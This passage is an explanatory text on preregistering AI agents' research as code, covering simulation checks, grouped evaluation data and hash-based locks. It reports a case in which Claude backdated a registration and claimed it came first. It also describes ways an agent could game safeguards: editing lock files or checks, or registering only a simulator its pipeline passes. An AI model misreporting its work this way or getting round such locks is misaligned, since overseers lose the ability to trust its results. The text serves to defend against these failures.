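Lakens and DeBruine use the example of an experiment that DeBruine published in 2002 on whether people treat those who look like relatives better than others. The 24 participants played a money game with partners whose photographs had a trace of either the participant's own face or somebody else's. Participants could trust a partner to share the money, and could share it themselves when a partner trusted them. They trusted lookalikes more often but did not share with them more often, and DeBruine concluded that resemblance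 can increase prosocial behaviour. Lakens and DeBruine point out that the 2002 paper did not specify whether an effect on one measure was enough to support the prediction, or what result would have counted against it.

They rewrote the prediction as a JSON file, a plain-text format made of labelled fields. For each measure, the file specifies a t-test and a 97.5% confidence interval for the difference between lookalikes and others. The interval is wider than the usual 95% to correct for running two tests. The file also sets 0.2 as the smallest difference worth caring about. A program then compares the intervals with these rules:

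- The prediction is corroborated if, on at least one measure, the interval's lower limit is above 0 and its upper limit is above 0.2.
- It is falsified if the upper limit is below 0.2 on both measures.
- Any other result is inconclusive.

In the 2002 data, the interval ran from 0.02 to 0.98 for trust and from −0.51 to 0.43 for reciprocation, so the program returns "corroborate". If both intervals had instead run from 0.05 to 0.15, both effects would have been statistically significant, but the program would have classified the prediction as falsified because the effects were too small to matter.

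The article inadvertently gives different rules for corroboration in its text and its file. One sentence in the text allows corroboration only if neither measure is statistically smaller than 0.2, but the file applies that condition only to the measure with the positive effect. If the interval for reciprocation had run from −0.5 to 0.1, the file would still return "corroborate", although the sentence rules that out.

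Lakens and DeBruine acknowledge that a prediction can be machine-readable and still make no sense. Writing one also takes effort, and some researchers will find that they can't specify what would falsify their idea. They count this discovery as a benefit, because such an idea isn't ready for a confirmatory test. Their example skips data preparation, since it starts from a tidy table with four counts per participant. Their format can point to scripts that prepare raw data, but somebody still has to write those scripts, and prose plans tend to be weakest at this step.

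### Prose, fixed fields and free code

A JSON file of this kind is a machine-readable plan, written in fixed fields that software can check and execute. It falls between a prose plan and a script the researcher writes freely.

| Form | What turns it into an analysis | Where freedom remains |
|---|---|---|
| Prose plan | A person or an agent interprets the text | Every point where the wording allows more than one reading |
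| Machine-readable plan | Existing software reads the fields and runs the matching analysis | Anything the form has no field for |
| Free code | A computer runs the script as it stands | Anything done outside the script, such as collecting the data |

*CONFIRM* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of the middle kind, built for brain imaging. A language model turns a research question into a plan, and fixed scripts carry it out. The sample plan tests whether the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory, is smaller in people with Alzheimer's dementia. Its fields specify the outcome, the two groups, the expected direction, five variables to adjust for, one dataset for the main test and another for replication, the number of comparisons, and the thresholds the result must pass. Software checks that the required fields are present and correctly formatted, then locks the plan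 before reading any outcome data.

The language model in this system never writes the statistical code, so it can't introduce an unusual choice there. But researchers can run only the kinds of study they can specify with the fields. The software's developers have also made many choices for them, and a mistake in a shared script would affect every study that used it.

Putting a plan into fields does not by itself make it executable. *preregr*, an R package, saves preregistration forms as JSON, so a program can find the answer to a question about exclusions, but the answer is still a sentence that somebody has to interpret. Vaccaro's template for experiments with AI agents asks for exact model versions, word-for-word prompts, rules for discarding refused or malformed responses, and a decision rule. Those answers can be very precise, but a person or agent still has to turn them into an analysis.

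Real deposits often mix the forms. The deposit for *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?* (2026), an audit of how coding assistants choose software, contains a prose protocol, a configuration file that all the study's programs read, the scoring rules, the random draw of projects and a list of file hashes, which are short codes that change if a file changes. A program compared the settings and counts in the protocol with those in the code before creating the deposit, and would have stopped if any disagreed. Such a check can catch a protocol that specifies 40 trials when the code runs 30, but it can't catch code that measures something other than what the protocol describes.

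### The filtering plan as code

The earlier example of an agent testing whether filtered training text improves a language model had a one-line plan: "compare accuracy, excluding failed runs". Written as pseudocode, which has the structure of a program but is easier to read, the plan might become:

```
 1  SEEDS = 1 to 20
 2  FINAL_STEP = 50000
 3  QUESTION_SETS = [general, science]
 4  SMALLEST_GAIN = 1.0              # percentage points

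 5  function failed(run):
 6      return run has no checkpoint at FINAL_STEP

 7  function accuracy(run):
 8      scores = [run.percent_correct(FINAL_STEP, s) for s in QUESTION_SETS]
 9      return mean(scores)          # each set counts equally

10  function planned_analysis(runs):
11      gains = []
12      for seed in SEEDS:
13          a = runs[seed, filtered]
14          b = runs[seed, unfiltered]
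15          if failed(a) or failed(b): skip this seed
16          add accuracy(a) - accuracy(b) to gains
17      low, high = t_interval(gains, confidence = 95%)
18      if high < SMALLEST_GAIN: verdict = "falsified"
19      else if low > 0: verdict = "corroborated"
20      else: verdict = "inconclusive"
21      return mean(gains), low, high, count(gains), verdict

22  runs = load("results.csv") if it exists, else simulate_runs(true_gain = 2)
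23  print report_analysis(planned_analysis(runs))
```

A seed is the number that fixes a run's random starting point. Each seed gives one pair of runs, one with filtering and one without. The last two lines follow Peikert and colleagues' design, in which the same program uses simulated results until the real ones exist. The code has to specify eight details that the prose left open.

| Line | What the code settles | What the prose left open |
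|---|---|---|
| 1 | Twenty pairs of runs | How many runs to compare |
| 2 | Score the model at step 50,000 | Whether to use the last checkpoint or the one with the best validation accuracy |
| 3 | Two named question sets | Which questions count |
| 6 | A run fails only if it never reaches the last step | Whether a run also fails if its training error shoots up or it scores no better than guessing |
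| 9 | Both question sets count equally | Whether the larger set should count for more |
| 15 | If one run in a pair fails, drop both | Whether to keep the other run or repeat the failed one |
| 17 | A two-sided t-test on pairs, expressed as a 95% interval | Which test to use |
| 18–20 | An interval entirely below one percentage point falsifies the prediction; otherwise, one entirely above zero supports it | What result would support or contradict the prediction |

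Four of these rows are the decisions that gave the prose plan 36 possible pipelines, and the code picks one of the 36. The other four are the number of runs, the question sets, the treatment of broken pairs and the verdict. These are easy to overlook when writing a prose plan, but the program can't run without them. If each of these four had only two reasonable answers, the prose plan would have allowed 36 × 2⁴ = 576 pipelines.

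In the earlier case where the two ways of averaging gave opposite results, line 9 would make the fall in accuracy the registered result, and the agent could not switch to the average that showed a small rise. Line 15, which drops broken pairs, is more debatable. If filtering makes training crash more often, dropping those pairs hides a real disadvantage of filtering. A reviewer can at least see this choice in the code before the experiment, and line 21 returns the number of surviving pairs so that the paper can report it.

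The pseudocode is short because it names some functions without showing the choices inside them. For example, `percent_correct` doesn't show how the program marks a correct answer with odd formatting. A registered script would have to include that rule, and a reviewer would have to open the function to find it. A code preregistration also needs some prose to give reasons, such as why one percentage point is the smallest gain that matters. The registration should specify whether the code or the prose governs if they conflict.

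### Precedents in medicine

Drug trials have long used part of this approach. The international guideline ICH E9 recommends writing a detailed statistical analysis plan before the researchers learn which patients received which treatment. Krishan, Stocken and colleagues (2015), in *Development of guidance for statistical analysis plans (SAPs) for clinical trials*, note that the guideline does not specify what the plan should contain. Some plans include table shells, which are the paper's planned tables with headings but no numbers. Peikert and colleagues describe these as typical, while *A template for the authoring of statistical analysis plans* describes them as rare. An empty table makes it harder to drop an unwelcome outcome, because the gap would show, but it doesn't specify how to calculate each number. The template recommends carrying out the whole plan on made-up treatment assignments,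 to reveal ambiguities before the statistician sees the real ones.

The closest precedent for registering the code itself comes from Observational Health Data Sciences and Informatics (OHDSI), the research community behind the experiment in which nine teams built nine different patient groups from one paper. Its studies cover hospitals and health databases that can't share patient records. In *OHDSI Network Research*, Kostka, Klebanov and Dempster explain that the lead investigator publishes a protocol and a package of code, and each site runs the package on its own records. The same package can run at every site because they all store their records in the same format. Only summary results leave each site, so the lead investigator never sees the other sites' patient records. The lead investigator can design the patient groups on synthetic records.

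OHDSI's Strategus software, which OHDSI (2022) presented at a symposium, also uses fixed fields. It takes one document that specifies the study's design, including the patient groups and analyses, and another that holds each site's technical settings. A site can therefore adapt the study to its own computers without changing the design.

*Best Practices to Design, Plan, and Execute Large-Scale Federated Analyses* (Burkard, Camprubi and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of drug shortages that ran shared code on 52 databases in 19 countries, covering more than 617 million people. The investigators tested the code on a few databases first and released it in stages, starting with a check that each site had enough relevant records. But Kostka and colleagues allow the team to make reasonable adjustments to the code after seeing results, so an OHDSI study counts as a code preregistration only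 if its investigators also fix the package in advance.

A research agent that runs its own computational experiments can meet OHDSI's main technical condition more easily than a hospital can, because the agent writes the program that produces the results file and can set the file's format before any results exist.

### When an agent writes the code

An agent that does the programming removes most of the labour that held the practice back. Peikert and colleagues suggested that researchers who found it hard to simulate data could add a statistician as a co-author, and Lakens and DeBruine listed the need for programming knowledge among the drawbacks of their format. *Articulating Assumptions in AI-Generated Scientific Analyses through Task Decomposition* (Hammad and Nojiri, 2026) describes a group of language-model agents that turn a written description of a particle-physics analysis into code.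 Using a model with 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, the agents took about 90 seconds on average to write, run and review an analysis. The code ran at the first attempt in all 50 trials.

Agents can also do much of the registration. Claude designed, ran, analysed and wrote up the studies in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) under a human author's direction. The project required every study to be preregistered before its first call to a model, but the paper reports two exceptions. In one, an analysis was registered a day after its result, in a document that claimed the registration came first. An agent can write a plan as easily after a result as before it, so a registration needs a date that can be verified without relying on the agent.

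A more basic problem is that an agent may settle an ambiguity without telling anyone. One of Hammad and Nojiri's descriptions specified a graph of the mass of a reconstructed top quark between 100 and 250 GeV, a unit physicists use for particle masses. In nine out of ten runs, the agents' code discarded every collision outside that range, although the range was meant only for the graph. Those runs kept 1,205 collisions. In the tenth, the agents read the range correctly and kept 1,777, but a separate mistake left the graph empty. Anyone who trusted the majority would have chosen the wrong version. A model more than twice the size made the same mistake about the range in all ten of its runs.

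If an agent registers such a script before seeing any data, the extra cut isn't p-hacking, because nobody chose it for its effect on the result. But the registered analysis no longer answers the researcher's question, and the mistake is now part of the official plan. A prose plan would have left the whole analysis open to change, including the mistake.

One remedy is to have a model look for ambiguities in the description before any agent writes code. Hammad and Nojiri tested this with six open models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. Each model read the same description of a top-quark analysis ten times and could report up to three ambiguities each time, with a question for the researcher about each one. Of the 172 reports, 38 were useful, 79 partly useful and 55 off-target. A useful report asked a clear question about a choice the description left open, such as whether "exactly one lepton"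 counted electrons and muons together or only one of the two kinds. A partly useful report noticed a relevant choice but asked about it badly, or asked about something the description had already settled.

The two largest models produced 30 of the 38 useful reports, so size seems to help. All six models tested are well behind current frontier models, and the test used a single description from one field. ChatGPT first classified the reports, and Hammad and Nojiri then reviewed its classifications. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how today's best agents would perform, but they show that noticing a choice and asking a good question about it are separate skills.

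In a later test, a newer model with 32 billion parameters read seven descriptions, again with a limit of three reports per reading. Of its 208 reports, 47 concerned choices that the descriptions left open and 143 concerned choices that they had already settled. The limit excluded some open questions that the model could find. The question of which jets (sprays of particles) should count towards a particular total appeared in six out of ten readings of the top-quark description without the limit, but never with it. A researcher could ask for the full list instead, but it averaged more than eight items per reading, many of them unnecessary.

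Hammad and Nojiri also tried checking the code after it was written. One agent described how the code implemented each item in the description, and another looked for mismatches. Neither caught the unrequested mass cut in any of the nine runs that had it, perhaps because the first agent worked from the description to the code and the cut wasn't in the description. Going through the script line by line and matching each step to a sentence in the description would reveal the cut as a step with no match.

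Rewriting the description more clearly worked better. In ten runs, the larger model made none of the three errors that Hammad and Nojiri tracked. Part of this improvement came from changing the request, because the new version told the agents to discard collisions outside the mass range. The smaller model also stopped making the original errors, but it made a new one, using the wrong threshold for selecting muons in all ten runs. A researcher who registers an agent's code therefore has to read the script, even when the description seems clear.

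## What does a trial run on simulated data show?

Even a careful reader can miss a mistake in a registered script. A trial run on simulated data, where the researcher knows the true effect, may catch it before any real data exist. A single run shows little more than that the script works. To find out how often its answers are right, the researcher runs it on thousands of simulated datasets, each generated with new random numbers. This takes little computation even when the real experiment takes a lot. For example, an agent that studies how language models learn only has to simulate the table of test scores, without training any models.

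### Data with no effect

If the simulator contains no effect, every effect the pipeline reports is a false positive, and the share of runs that report one estimates the false-positive rate. When the true rate is α and the researcher runs R simulations, the estimate has a standard error of

√(α(1 − α) / R)

With 2,000 simulated runs and a false-positive rate near 5%, the standard error of the estimated rate is about 0.5 percentage points, so the estimate for a sound pipeline will usually fall between 4% and 6%. With 100 runs, the standard error is about 2.2 percentage points, and a pipeline with a true rate of 9% could easily pass for a sound one.

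Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, ran 2,000 simulations in which four equally good models answered the same 400 questions. Testing all six pairs of models at the usual 5% threshold gave at least one false positive in 19.2% of runs. Dividing the threshold by six reduced this to 4.2%, and a single test of whether the four models differed at all gave 5.2%. Both rates are close enough to 5% to be sound. The formula for independent tests predicts 26%, but the simulation automatically accounts for the overlap between pairs.

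### Data with a planted effect

The researcher also has to add a known effect to the simulated data and check whether the pipeline detects it, because a pipeline that never reports an effect has no false positives. The study's power is the share of runs in which the pipeline detects the effect.

Take the registered script for the filtering experiment, which compares 20 pairs of training runs and treats a gain below one percentage point as too small to matter. Suppose the gain varies from pair to pair with a standard deviation of 3 points. The script would then return these verdicts:

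| True gain | Corroborated | Falsified | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 2.5% | 29% | 68% |
| 1 point | 29% | 2.5% | 68% |
| 2 points | 81% | 0% | 19% |

The study has a good chance of detecting a gain of 2 points. But if filtering does nothing, about two thirds of such studies would be inconclusive, and the agent would need about 73 pairs to have an 80% chance of falsifying the prediction. It's better to learn this before starting the training runs.

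Planted effects also show whether the estimates are accurate. With a true gain of 1 point, the studies that end in "corroborated" report about 1.8 points on average, because only samples with larger observed gains meet the threshold. Peikert and colleagues found a different distortion when they simulated the two tests in their 2021 tutorial on preregistering code. The t-test recovered the planted effect size, but the Mann–Whitney–Wilcoxon test overestimated it when the data were skewed. They also cite a review of 210 preregistrations, 174 of which included a power calculation; the reviewers could reproduce only 34. A registered simulation avoids this problem because anyone can rerun it.

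### Damaged data

Real results files contain missing values, crashed runs and duplicates, and a script can turn all of these into plausible numbers. For example, if an answer is missing, the script may skip the question or mark it wrong, and running the script on a simulated file with a few blanks shows which it does.

Duplicate results make a study look larger than it is. If a restarted job writes its results again, the pipeline may count 20 pairs as 40, which gives the t-test a false-positive rate of about 17%.

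Crashes do more harm when they depend on the outcome. The filtering script drops a pair if either run fails. Suppose filtering has no effect on accuracy, but the fifth of filtered runs that would have scored lowest crash before finishing. The surviving pairs then show an average gain of about 0.7 points, and the script returns "corroborated" about 18% of the time instead of 2.5%. A reviewer might accept the rule for dropping pairs when reading it but reject it after seeing this result.

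The same problem affects studies of people. In *Declaring and Diagnosing Research Designs*, Blair, Cooper and colleagues (2019) simulated a published trial of community monitoring of health services in rural Uganda. The trial measured child deaths and the weight of surviving infants. If monitoring saves the weakest infants, their weights are counted in the treated villages but not in the others, where such infants die, so the estimated effect on weight is too low. Blair and colleagues suggested analysing weight only at ages where monitoring had not changed survival, which reduces the bias but leaves fewer children to compare.

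The code should respond to some kinds of damaged data with an error message. The trial run should also test extreme results, such as a model answering every question correctly. In that case, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the model's accuracy were known exactly (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*).

### A simulator that leaves out the grouping

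Passing these tests means little if the simulator lacks something that matters in the real data. Suppose an agent compares two language models on a reading test with 50 passages and 20 questions about each. For every question it subtracts one model's score from the other's, and it runs a t-test on the 1,000 differences. The t-test treats the differences as independent. But a model that misreads a passage tends to do badly on several questions about it, so the differences within a passage are correlated, say at 0.1.

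Survey statisticians measure the damage with the design effect, the factor by which grouping increases the variance of an average. *GYROval* (2026), a paper on testing language models' cultural values, quotes the formula from the statistician Leslie Kish. For groups of m questions with a correlation of ρ, the design effect is

1 + (m − 1)ρ = 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9

The true standard error is therefore √2.9, or 1.70, times the one the t-test uses. The test reports significance when the average difference exceeds 1.96 times the standard error it uses, which is 1.15 times the true standard error. If the models don't really differ, chance produces a difference that large about 25% of the time.

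Whether a trial run reveals this depends on a few lines of the simulator:

```
function simulate_independent():
    for each of 1,000 questions:
        difference = random(mean 0, variance 1.0)

function simulate_grouped():
    for each of 50 passages:
        shared = random(mean 0, variance 0.1)
        for each of its 20 questions:
            difference = shared + random(mean 0, variance 0.9)
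```

Neither function simulates a real difference between the models. In 2,000 runs on data from `simulate_independent()`, the faulty pipeline gives about 100 false positives, the expected number, so it passes. On data from `simulate_grouped()`, it gives about 500.

The researcher may not know the correlation in advance, but can run the simulation for several values.

| Correlation within a passage | Design effect | Independent questions that would be as informative | False-positive rate |
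|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1,000 | 5% |
| 0.01 | 1.19 | 840 | 7% |
| 0.05 | 1.95 | 513 | 16% |
| 0.1 | 2.9 | 345 | 25% |
| 0.3 | 6.7 | 149 | 45% |

A correlation of 0.1 is not extreme. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) compared the standard errors of Anthropic models' scores with and without an allowance for grouping. The grouped standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one on DROP, a reading test with about 16 questions per passage. It was 1.88 times as large on MGSM, which gives each maths problem in ten languages, and 1.10 times as large on RACE-H, which has about three questions per passage. By Kish's formula, these ratios imply correlations of roughly 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. These correlations are for one model's scores. They may be lower for the differences between two models' scores, because subtracting removes the difficulty that both models share.

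The simplest repair is to average the differences within each passage and run the t-test on the 50 averages. This returns the false-positive rate to 5% under both simulators. Other repairs need testing at the study's actual size. Miller recommends a clustered standard error, which adds the correlations within groups to the usual formula, but Bowyer and colleagues found in simulations that confidence intervals based on it were also unreliable in small samples. According to *GYROval*, tests with only 11 to 20 groups have false-positive rates of 8% to 12% instead of 5%. A repair can also fail without warning. In an early version of one simulation, Mandujano Reyes fitted a model designed to detect grouping, and it sometimes estimated the grouping as zero even though the simulator had included it.

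The faulty pipeline would look better than the correct one in a power calculation. If the correct test has 80% power for some difference between the models, the test that ignores grouping will report that difference about 95% of the time, because it reports differences more often whether or not they exist. An agent told to choose the analysis with the highest power would therefore choose the wrong one, so the researcher should compare power only among pipelines that have passed the test on simulated data with no effect.

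### When one agent writes both programs

An agent that overlooks the grouping when it writes the analysis will probably overlook it in the simulator too. The pipeline will then show a false-positive rate of 5% over 2,000 runs, and the registration will include what looks like strong evidence that the analysis is sound. More runs would not reveal the error, because they would only give a more precise estimate of the false-positive rate for data without the grouping.

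Girshovitz, Zeltzer and Gilad-Bachrach (2026), in *Automated Synthesis and Adversarial Validation of Executable Causal Research Pipelines*, built a system that tries to make such tests harder to pass. One group of agents agrees on a protocol for estimating a causal effect. Another group writes the analysis script and a simulator, which produces a clean dataset and up to three others that each violate an assumption of the method. The script must recover the planted effect and flag the violations, and a fixing agent revises it for up to 12 rounds. The agents writing the script can't see the true effect, so they can't write the answer into it.

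Hiding the answer does not prevent shared mistakes. The script and the simulator follow the same protocol, so a feature missing from the protocol could be missing from both. The five agents that specify, plan, write, audit and fix the script also all run on Claude Opus 4.6, so they could make the same mistakes. Among the particle-physics agents described earlier, nine runs out of ten misread the same instruction in the same way.

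Girshovitz and colleagues tried the system on 33 published studies with real data and compared it with a single script from the same model. For precise questions, the system's estimates were closer to the published ones, with an average error of 30% against the single script's 39%. For vague questions, the single script's estimates were closer. The system more often failed to give a confidence interval, in 11 studies against 7 for precise questions and 13 against 5 for vague ones. Some of these failures were crashes, but in others the system had detected that the data lacked something the method required. The comparison is a weak test of simulation itself because some of the final scripts never passed before the rounds ran out. The system cost about $12 per study, compared with 15 cents for the single script.

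### Other sources of test data

The most direct remedy is to have someone else write the simulator from a description of how the data will arise, without seeing the analysis. If the simulator and the analysis disagree, that is informative even before anyone knows which is wrong. This approach takes more work, and whoever writes the simulator has to understand the experiment. A different AI model is quicker than a person, but it may have learned the same habits from similar training data.

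Real data contain features that no author thought to simulate. Peikert and colleagues suggest collecting the data first, then shuffling each column separately before anyone writes the analysis. Shuffling keeps the values realistic but breaks the links between variables. Guidelines for clinical trials already recommend checking a plan on blinded data.

If the reading test's table has one column of scores for each model, shuffling the scores within each column leaves the averages unchanged, so anyone can still see which model did better. Shuffling also scatters each passage's questions, which removes the correlation, so the faulty pipeline passes again. A better method is to choose at random, for each passage, whether to swap the two models' names on all its questions. This hides the result and keeps the correlation, but only somebody who has thought of the grouping would do it. A person or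 program also has to hold the original data and not show it to the agent.

Gunsilius and colleagues used a related method to test a procedure for replaying a whole agent. They added a column to a real dataset for a randomised treatment that nobody had received, so its true effect was zero. For the test to be fair, the invented treatment has to be assigned in the same way as the planned one, for example to whole schools if the experiment will treat whole schools.

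Pilot data come from a small trial run of the experiment. They reveal unexpected file formats and typical crash rates, but a few passages give only a rough estimate of the correlation within groups. Pilot data can't provide a false-positive rate, because nobody knows the true effect. Peikert and colleagues warn that pilot data must stay out of the final analysis and that researchers should disclose any data they saw before registering. An agent running inexpensive experiments could also run the complete study and call it a pilot.

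These sources work best together. Researchers can use a pilot to choose realistic values for a simulator, then use the simulator to generate data for which they know the true answer, which they don't know for the pilot data.

### Declaring a whole design

Blair and colleagues offer a general way to organise such tests, with free software called DeclareDesign. The researcher declares four parts of the study in code.

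| Part | In the reading test |
|---|---|
| Model: how the world might work | 50 passages, 20 questions each, a correlation of 0.1 and a chosen true difference |
| Inquiry: the question | The average difference in accuracy between the two models |
| Data strategy: how the data arise | Draw the passages at random and give every question to both models |
| Answer strategy: the analysis | Average the differences within each passage, then run a t-test |

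The software simulates the design many times and reports properties such as power, bias (the average error of the estimate) and coverage (how often the confidence interval contains the truth). Blair and colleagues want this to replace the checklists that registries use. They consider a plan detailed enough if someone can calculate the properties that matter from it. Calculating bias, for example, requires a clearly defined inquiry, because an estimate's error can't be measured without a specified target. In 2017 they examined 30 tools for planning studies, mostly power calculators, and found none that could calculate bias or coverage.

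The researcher can change one part and run everything again. The manual for the current version, *A Tidyverse-First Research Design Declaration and Diagnosis Tool* by Coppock, Blair and colleagues, says the declared model does not have to be correct, and recommends trying models the researcher doubts to see whether the design still works under them. In the reading test, that means raising the correlation from 0 to 0.3 to see where the analysis stops working. If an analysis crashes on a simulated dataset, the software records the error and continues. But the manual's example of a custom summary averages only the runs that produced an estimate, so a researcher should also report how many failed.

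Blair and colleagues acknowledge that a researcher can choose assumptions that let a design pass any test. Siepe, Bartoš and colleagues (2026), in *Why, When, And How To (Or Not To) Preregister A Simulation Study*, say that simulations also give researchers many degrees of freedom, in how they generate the data, which methods they compare, how they measure performance and what they report. An agent could write ten simulators and register the one its pipeline passes. The registration should therefore contain the simulator, the number of runs and all the assumptions tested, including those under which the analysis failed. If the agent revised the script until it passed, it should run the final version again with new random numbers, because one of many attempts can pass by luck.

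### What readers can work out from the code

A trial run also helps people who had no part in the study. Peikert, Ernst and Brandmaier (2023), in *Why does preregistration increase the persuasiveness of evidence?*, explain this with Bayes' rule. Let H be the hypothesis and E the evidence for it, such as a significant result. After seeing E, a reader should believe H with probability

P(H|E) = P(H) P(E|H) / [P(H) P(E|H) + P(¬H) P(E|¬H)]

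P(H) is the reader's prior belief in the hypothesis, P(E|H) is the power, and P(E|¬H) is the chance of getting the evidence if the hypothesis is false. Suppose the prior belief is 0.2 and the power is 0.8. If P(E|¬H) is 5%, a significant result should raise the belief to 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.04), or 0.80. If it is 25%, as in the reading test with the grouping ignored, the belief should rise only to 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.20), or 0.44, even though the paper would look the same.

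Readers usually don't know P(E|¬H), the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is false, because they can't see what else the researchers tried. Peikert, Ernst and Brandmaier argue that the main purpose of preregistration is to reduce this uncertainty. In their example, the prior is 0.1 and the power is 0.8. A reader who knows that P(E|¬H) is 1% ends up 90% confident in the hypothesis, compared with 22% for a reader who knows only that it lies between 1% and 100%, with every value equally likely.

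This drop comes from the assumption that hidden choices can raise the chance of a false positive but not lower it, rather than from uncertainty itself. Replacing the second reader's range with its average, about 50%, and applying Bayes' rule gives an even lower answer, 15%. The assumption is reasonable when researchers want a positive result, but much less so when they have no preference.

The argument also applies to exploratory work. A registered program might search through many variables and have a false-positive rate of 20%. With the same prior and power, a reader who knows that rate would give a positive result a 31% chance of being true, compared with 15% for a reader who knows only that the rate is at least 20%. A weak result can be more useful than an apparently strong one if only the weak result's error rate is known.

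Readers can estimate the false-positive rate themselves by running the registered code on simulated data with no effect, using their own simulator if they distrust the author's. The one-line prose plan for the filtering experiment allowed 36 pipelines. A reader could simulate each of them but could not tell which one the agent would run, or whether it would choose after seeing the results. Peikert, Ernst and Brandmaier accept that a prose plan can also reduce the uncertainty, but someone would have to program it before running a simulation.

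The simulated error rate is usually a minimum because it covers errors from the statistics but not, for example, the chance that one model had seen the test questions during training. Rubin (2025) rejects the emphasis on error rates, arguing that inflated false-positive rates matter in a philosophy that judges tests by how often they err, but not in Karl Popper's approach, which centres on theories. That objection is weaker for an automated experiment whose main output is a claim of statistical significance. A reader's estimate also applies only to the code the reader ran, not to a result the agent obtained with a later version.

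## How is committed code kept from changing, and does that reduce false claims?

A simulated false-positive rate applies to a result only if the same code produced both. To guarantee this, a researcher can lock the registered files. A complete lock combines a hash of every file, a timestamp from outside the project, a program that does not run if any hash differs, and a rule about who can edit what.

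### How a lock works

SHA-256, a common hashing method, turns a file of any size into a string of 64 characters, called a hash. Changing a single comma in the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody has published two different files with the same one. A researcher can therefore publish the hash of a script today and the script itself next year, and anyone can recompute the hash to check that the script hasn't changed. For a large project, the researcher lists the hashes of all the files in another file, called a manifest, and publishes the manifest's hash.

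A hash contains no date. OpenTimestamps' *A timestamping proof standard* describes how to add one by recording the hash in the Bitcoin blockchain, a public ledger that is very hard to rewrite. The plan can stay private because the user's browser computes the hash. Starling Lab, a research lab at Stanford, lists blockchain recording as one of two workable methods. The other is the Time-Stamp Protocol, in which a trusted organisation signs the hash together with the time. Posting the plan on a public registry such as the OSF also gives it a date that the researcher doesn't control.

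The program that runs the experiment can then check the files before it starts. For the filtering experiment, it might look like this:

```
LOCK = read("lock.json")        # file names, hashes and settings

for path, registered_hash in LOCK.files:
    if sha256(path) != registered_hash:
        stop("changed since registration: " + path)
if installed_software() != LOCK.software:
    stop("different software")

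runs = train_and_score(LOCK.seeds)
print report_analysis(planned_analysis(runs))
```

If the agent changes how the script averages accuracy, the script's hash no longer matches the one in `lock.json` and the training never starts. The check also catches accidents, such as running an old copy of a file. But an agent that edits the script could also put the new hash into `lock.json`, and the program would run. The hash of `lock.json` therefore needs the outside timestamp, so that a reader can recompute the hash and see that the file is not the registered one.

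Preventing such an edit is better than discovering it later. Once the plan is final, a separate account can hold the lock and run the experiment, so the agent can read the registered files but not write to them. *How a Prediction Dies* (2026) describes a platform for groups of language-model agents that has no function for changing a record after an agent has posted it, so a revised criterion has to be a new record with its own date. An agent that can edit the lock, the program that checks it or the evaluation settings can defeat all the other protections.

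### What to lock besides the script

Locking only the analysis script leaves the rest of the experiment open to change. Suppose the filtering agent uses a language model hosted on its provider's servers to decide which training text is low quality. The agent could then change the result without touching the script.

| What to lock | What the agent could otherwise do |
|---|---|
| Prompts | Reword the definition of low-quality text until filtering helps |
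| Model version | Use one model for the first ten pairs of runs and a newer one for the rest |
| Random seeds | Train 100 pairs and report the best 20 |
| Configuration | Train the filtered models for longer |
| Software environment | Switch to a version of the statistics package that gives a smaller p-value |
| Data and scoring rules | Drop a question set, or accept answers in a looser format |

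*Don't Pick a Winner* (2026), a study of how language models handle conflicting knowledge, also locked the commands for running every competing method. This matters because a researcher can make a new method look good by running the older ones badly. The study hashed those commands along with the system, data, scorer and hypotheses before any model had produced an output, and then ran each test once.

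Hashing a configuration file shows that nobody changed it, but not that it was right to begin with. *Can a search hold its own bar?* (2026), a study of automated strategy discovery, used automated tests to check that the experiment contained exactly the planned conditions and that each one differed from its comparison condition only in the planned respect. The tests also read fixed values from the original record, because retyping them could introduce errors.

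Sometimes a random seed has to stay secret, for example when it generates the problems that will test an agent. The researcher can then publish only a hash of the seed combined with a long random string, called a salt. Without a salt, someone could find the seed by hashing every candidate, since seeds are often small numbers. Revealing the seed and the salt later proves that the researcher chose the seed before publishing the hash.

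### Models that change behind a fixed name

Users can't hash a hosted model because they don't have its files, so the lock can record only the model's name. *Specification and Detection of LLM Code Smells* (2025) recommends always specifying a dated snapshot, such as "gpt-4o-2024-11-20", rather than a moving alias such as "gpt-4o", which the provider can point to a newer model. Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, had to use an OpenAI model without a dated snapshot, and so deposited the model's raw outputs to let readers repeat the calculations even if the model changes.

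Providers can also change what they run under a given name. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) notes that they may do so, often without telling users, for safety, to save money or because their infrastructure changes. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) measured how often this happens by querying 189 hosted models from ten providers every hour for more than four months. Each query asked for a single token (a word or part of a word), and the study recorded the probabilities the model assigned, which shift when the model changes.

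The results for nine of those providers total 37 likely changes in about 43 years of combined monitoring, or a little under one per model per year. The rate ranged from 2.2 a year at Fireworks to none at OpenAI and Hyperbolic. At the average rate, an experiment that uses one hosted model for two weeks has about a 3% chance of the model changing partway through.

*Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) repeated the same prediction task on GPT models for 18 months and found a large shift in accuracy within a single day, after OpenAI changed an endpoint (the address programs use to reach a model).

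An open model, whose weights anyone can download, solves the problem only if the researcher runs a hashed copy. *Log Probability Tracking* found undisclosed changes among hosted open models too. When the experiment needs a hosted model, the agent can run the same one-token check before, during and after it. Hourly checks would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146 and $332 for two older methods. The check can't restore the old model, but it can identify the runs that a change may have affected. It requires the provider to report token probabilities, although *Token-Efficient Change Detection* offers a method that doesn't need them.

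### Two locked experiments

In *SlowLab*, Ding and Feng (2026) tested how well AI agents plan experiments that take months. Each agent managed four simulated greenhouse compartments for a year, choosing settings such as temperature and lighting, and then recommended one set. Ding and Feng compared three inexpensive language models with a conventional optimisation program on 48 simulated sites.

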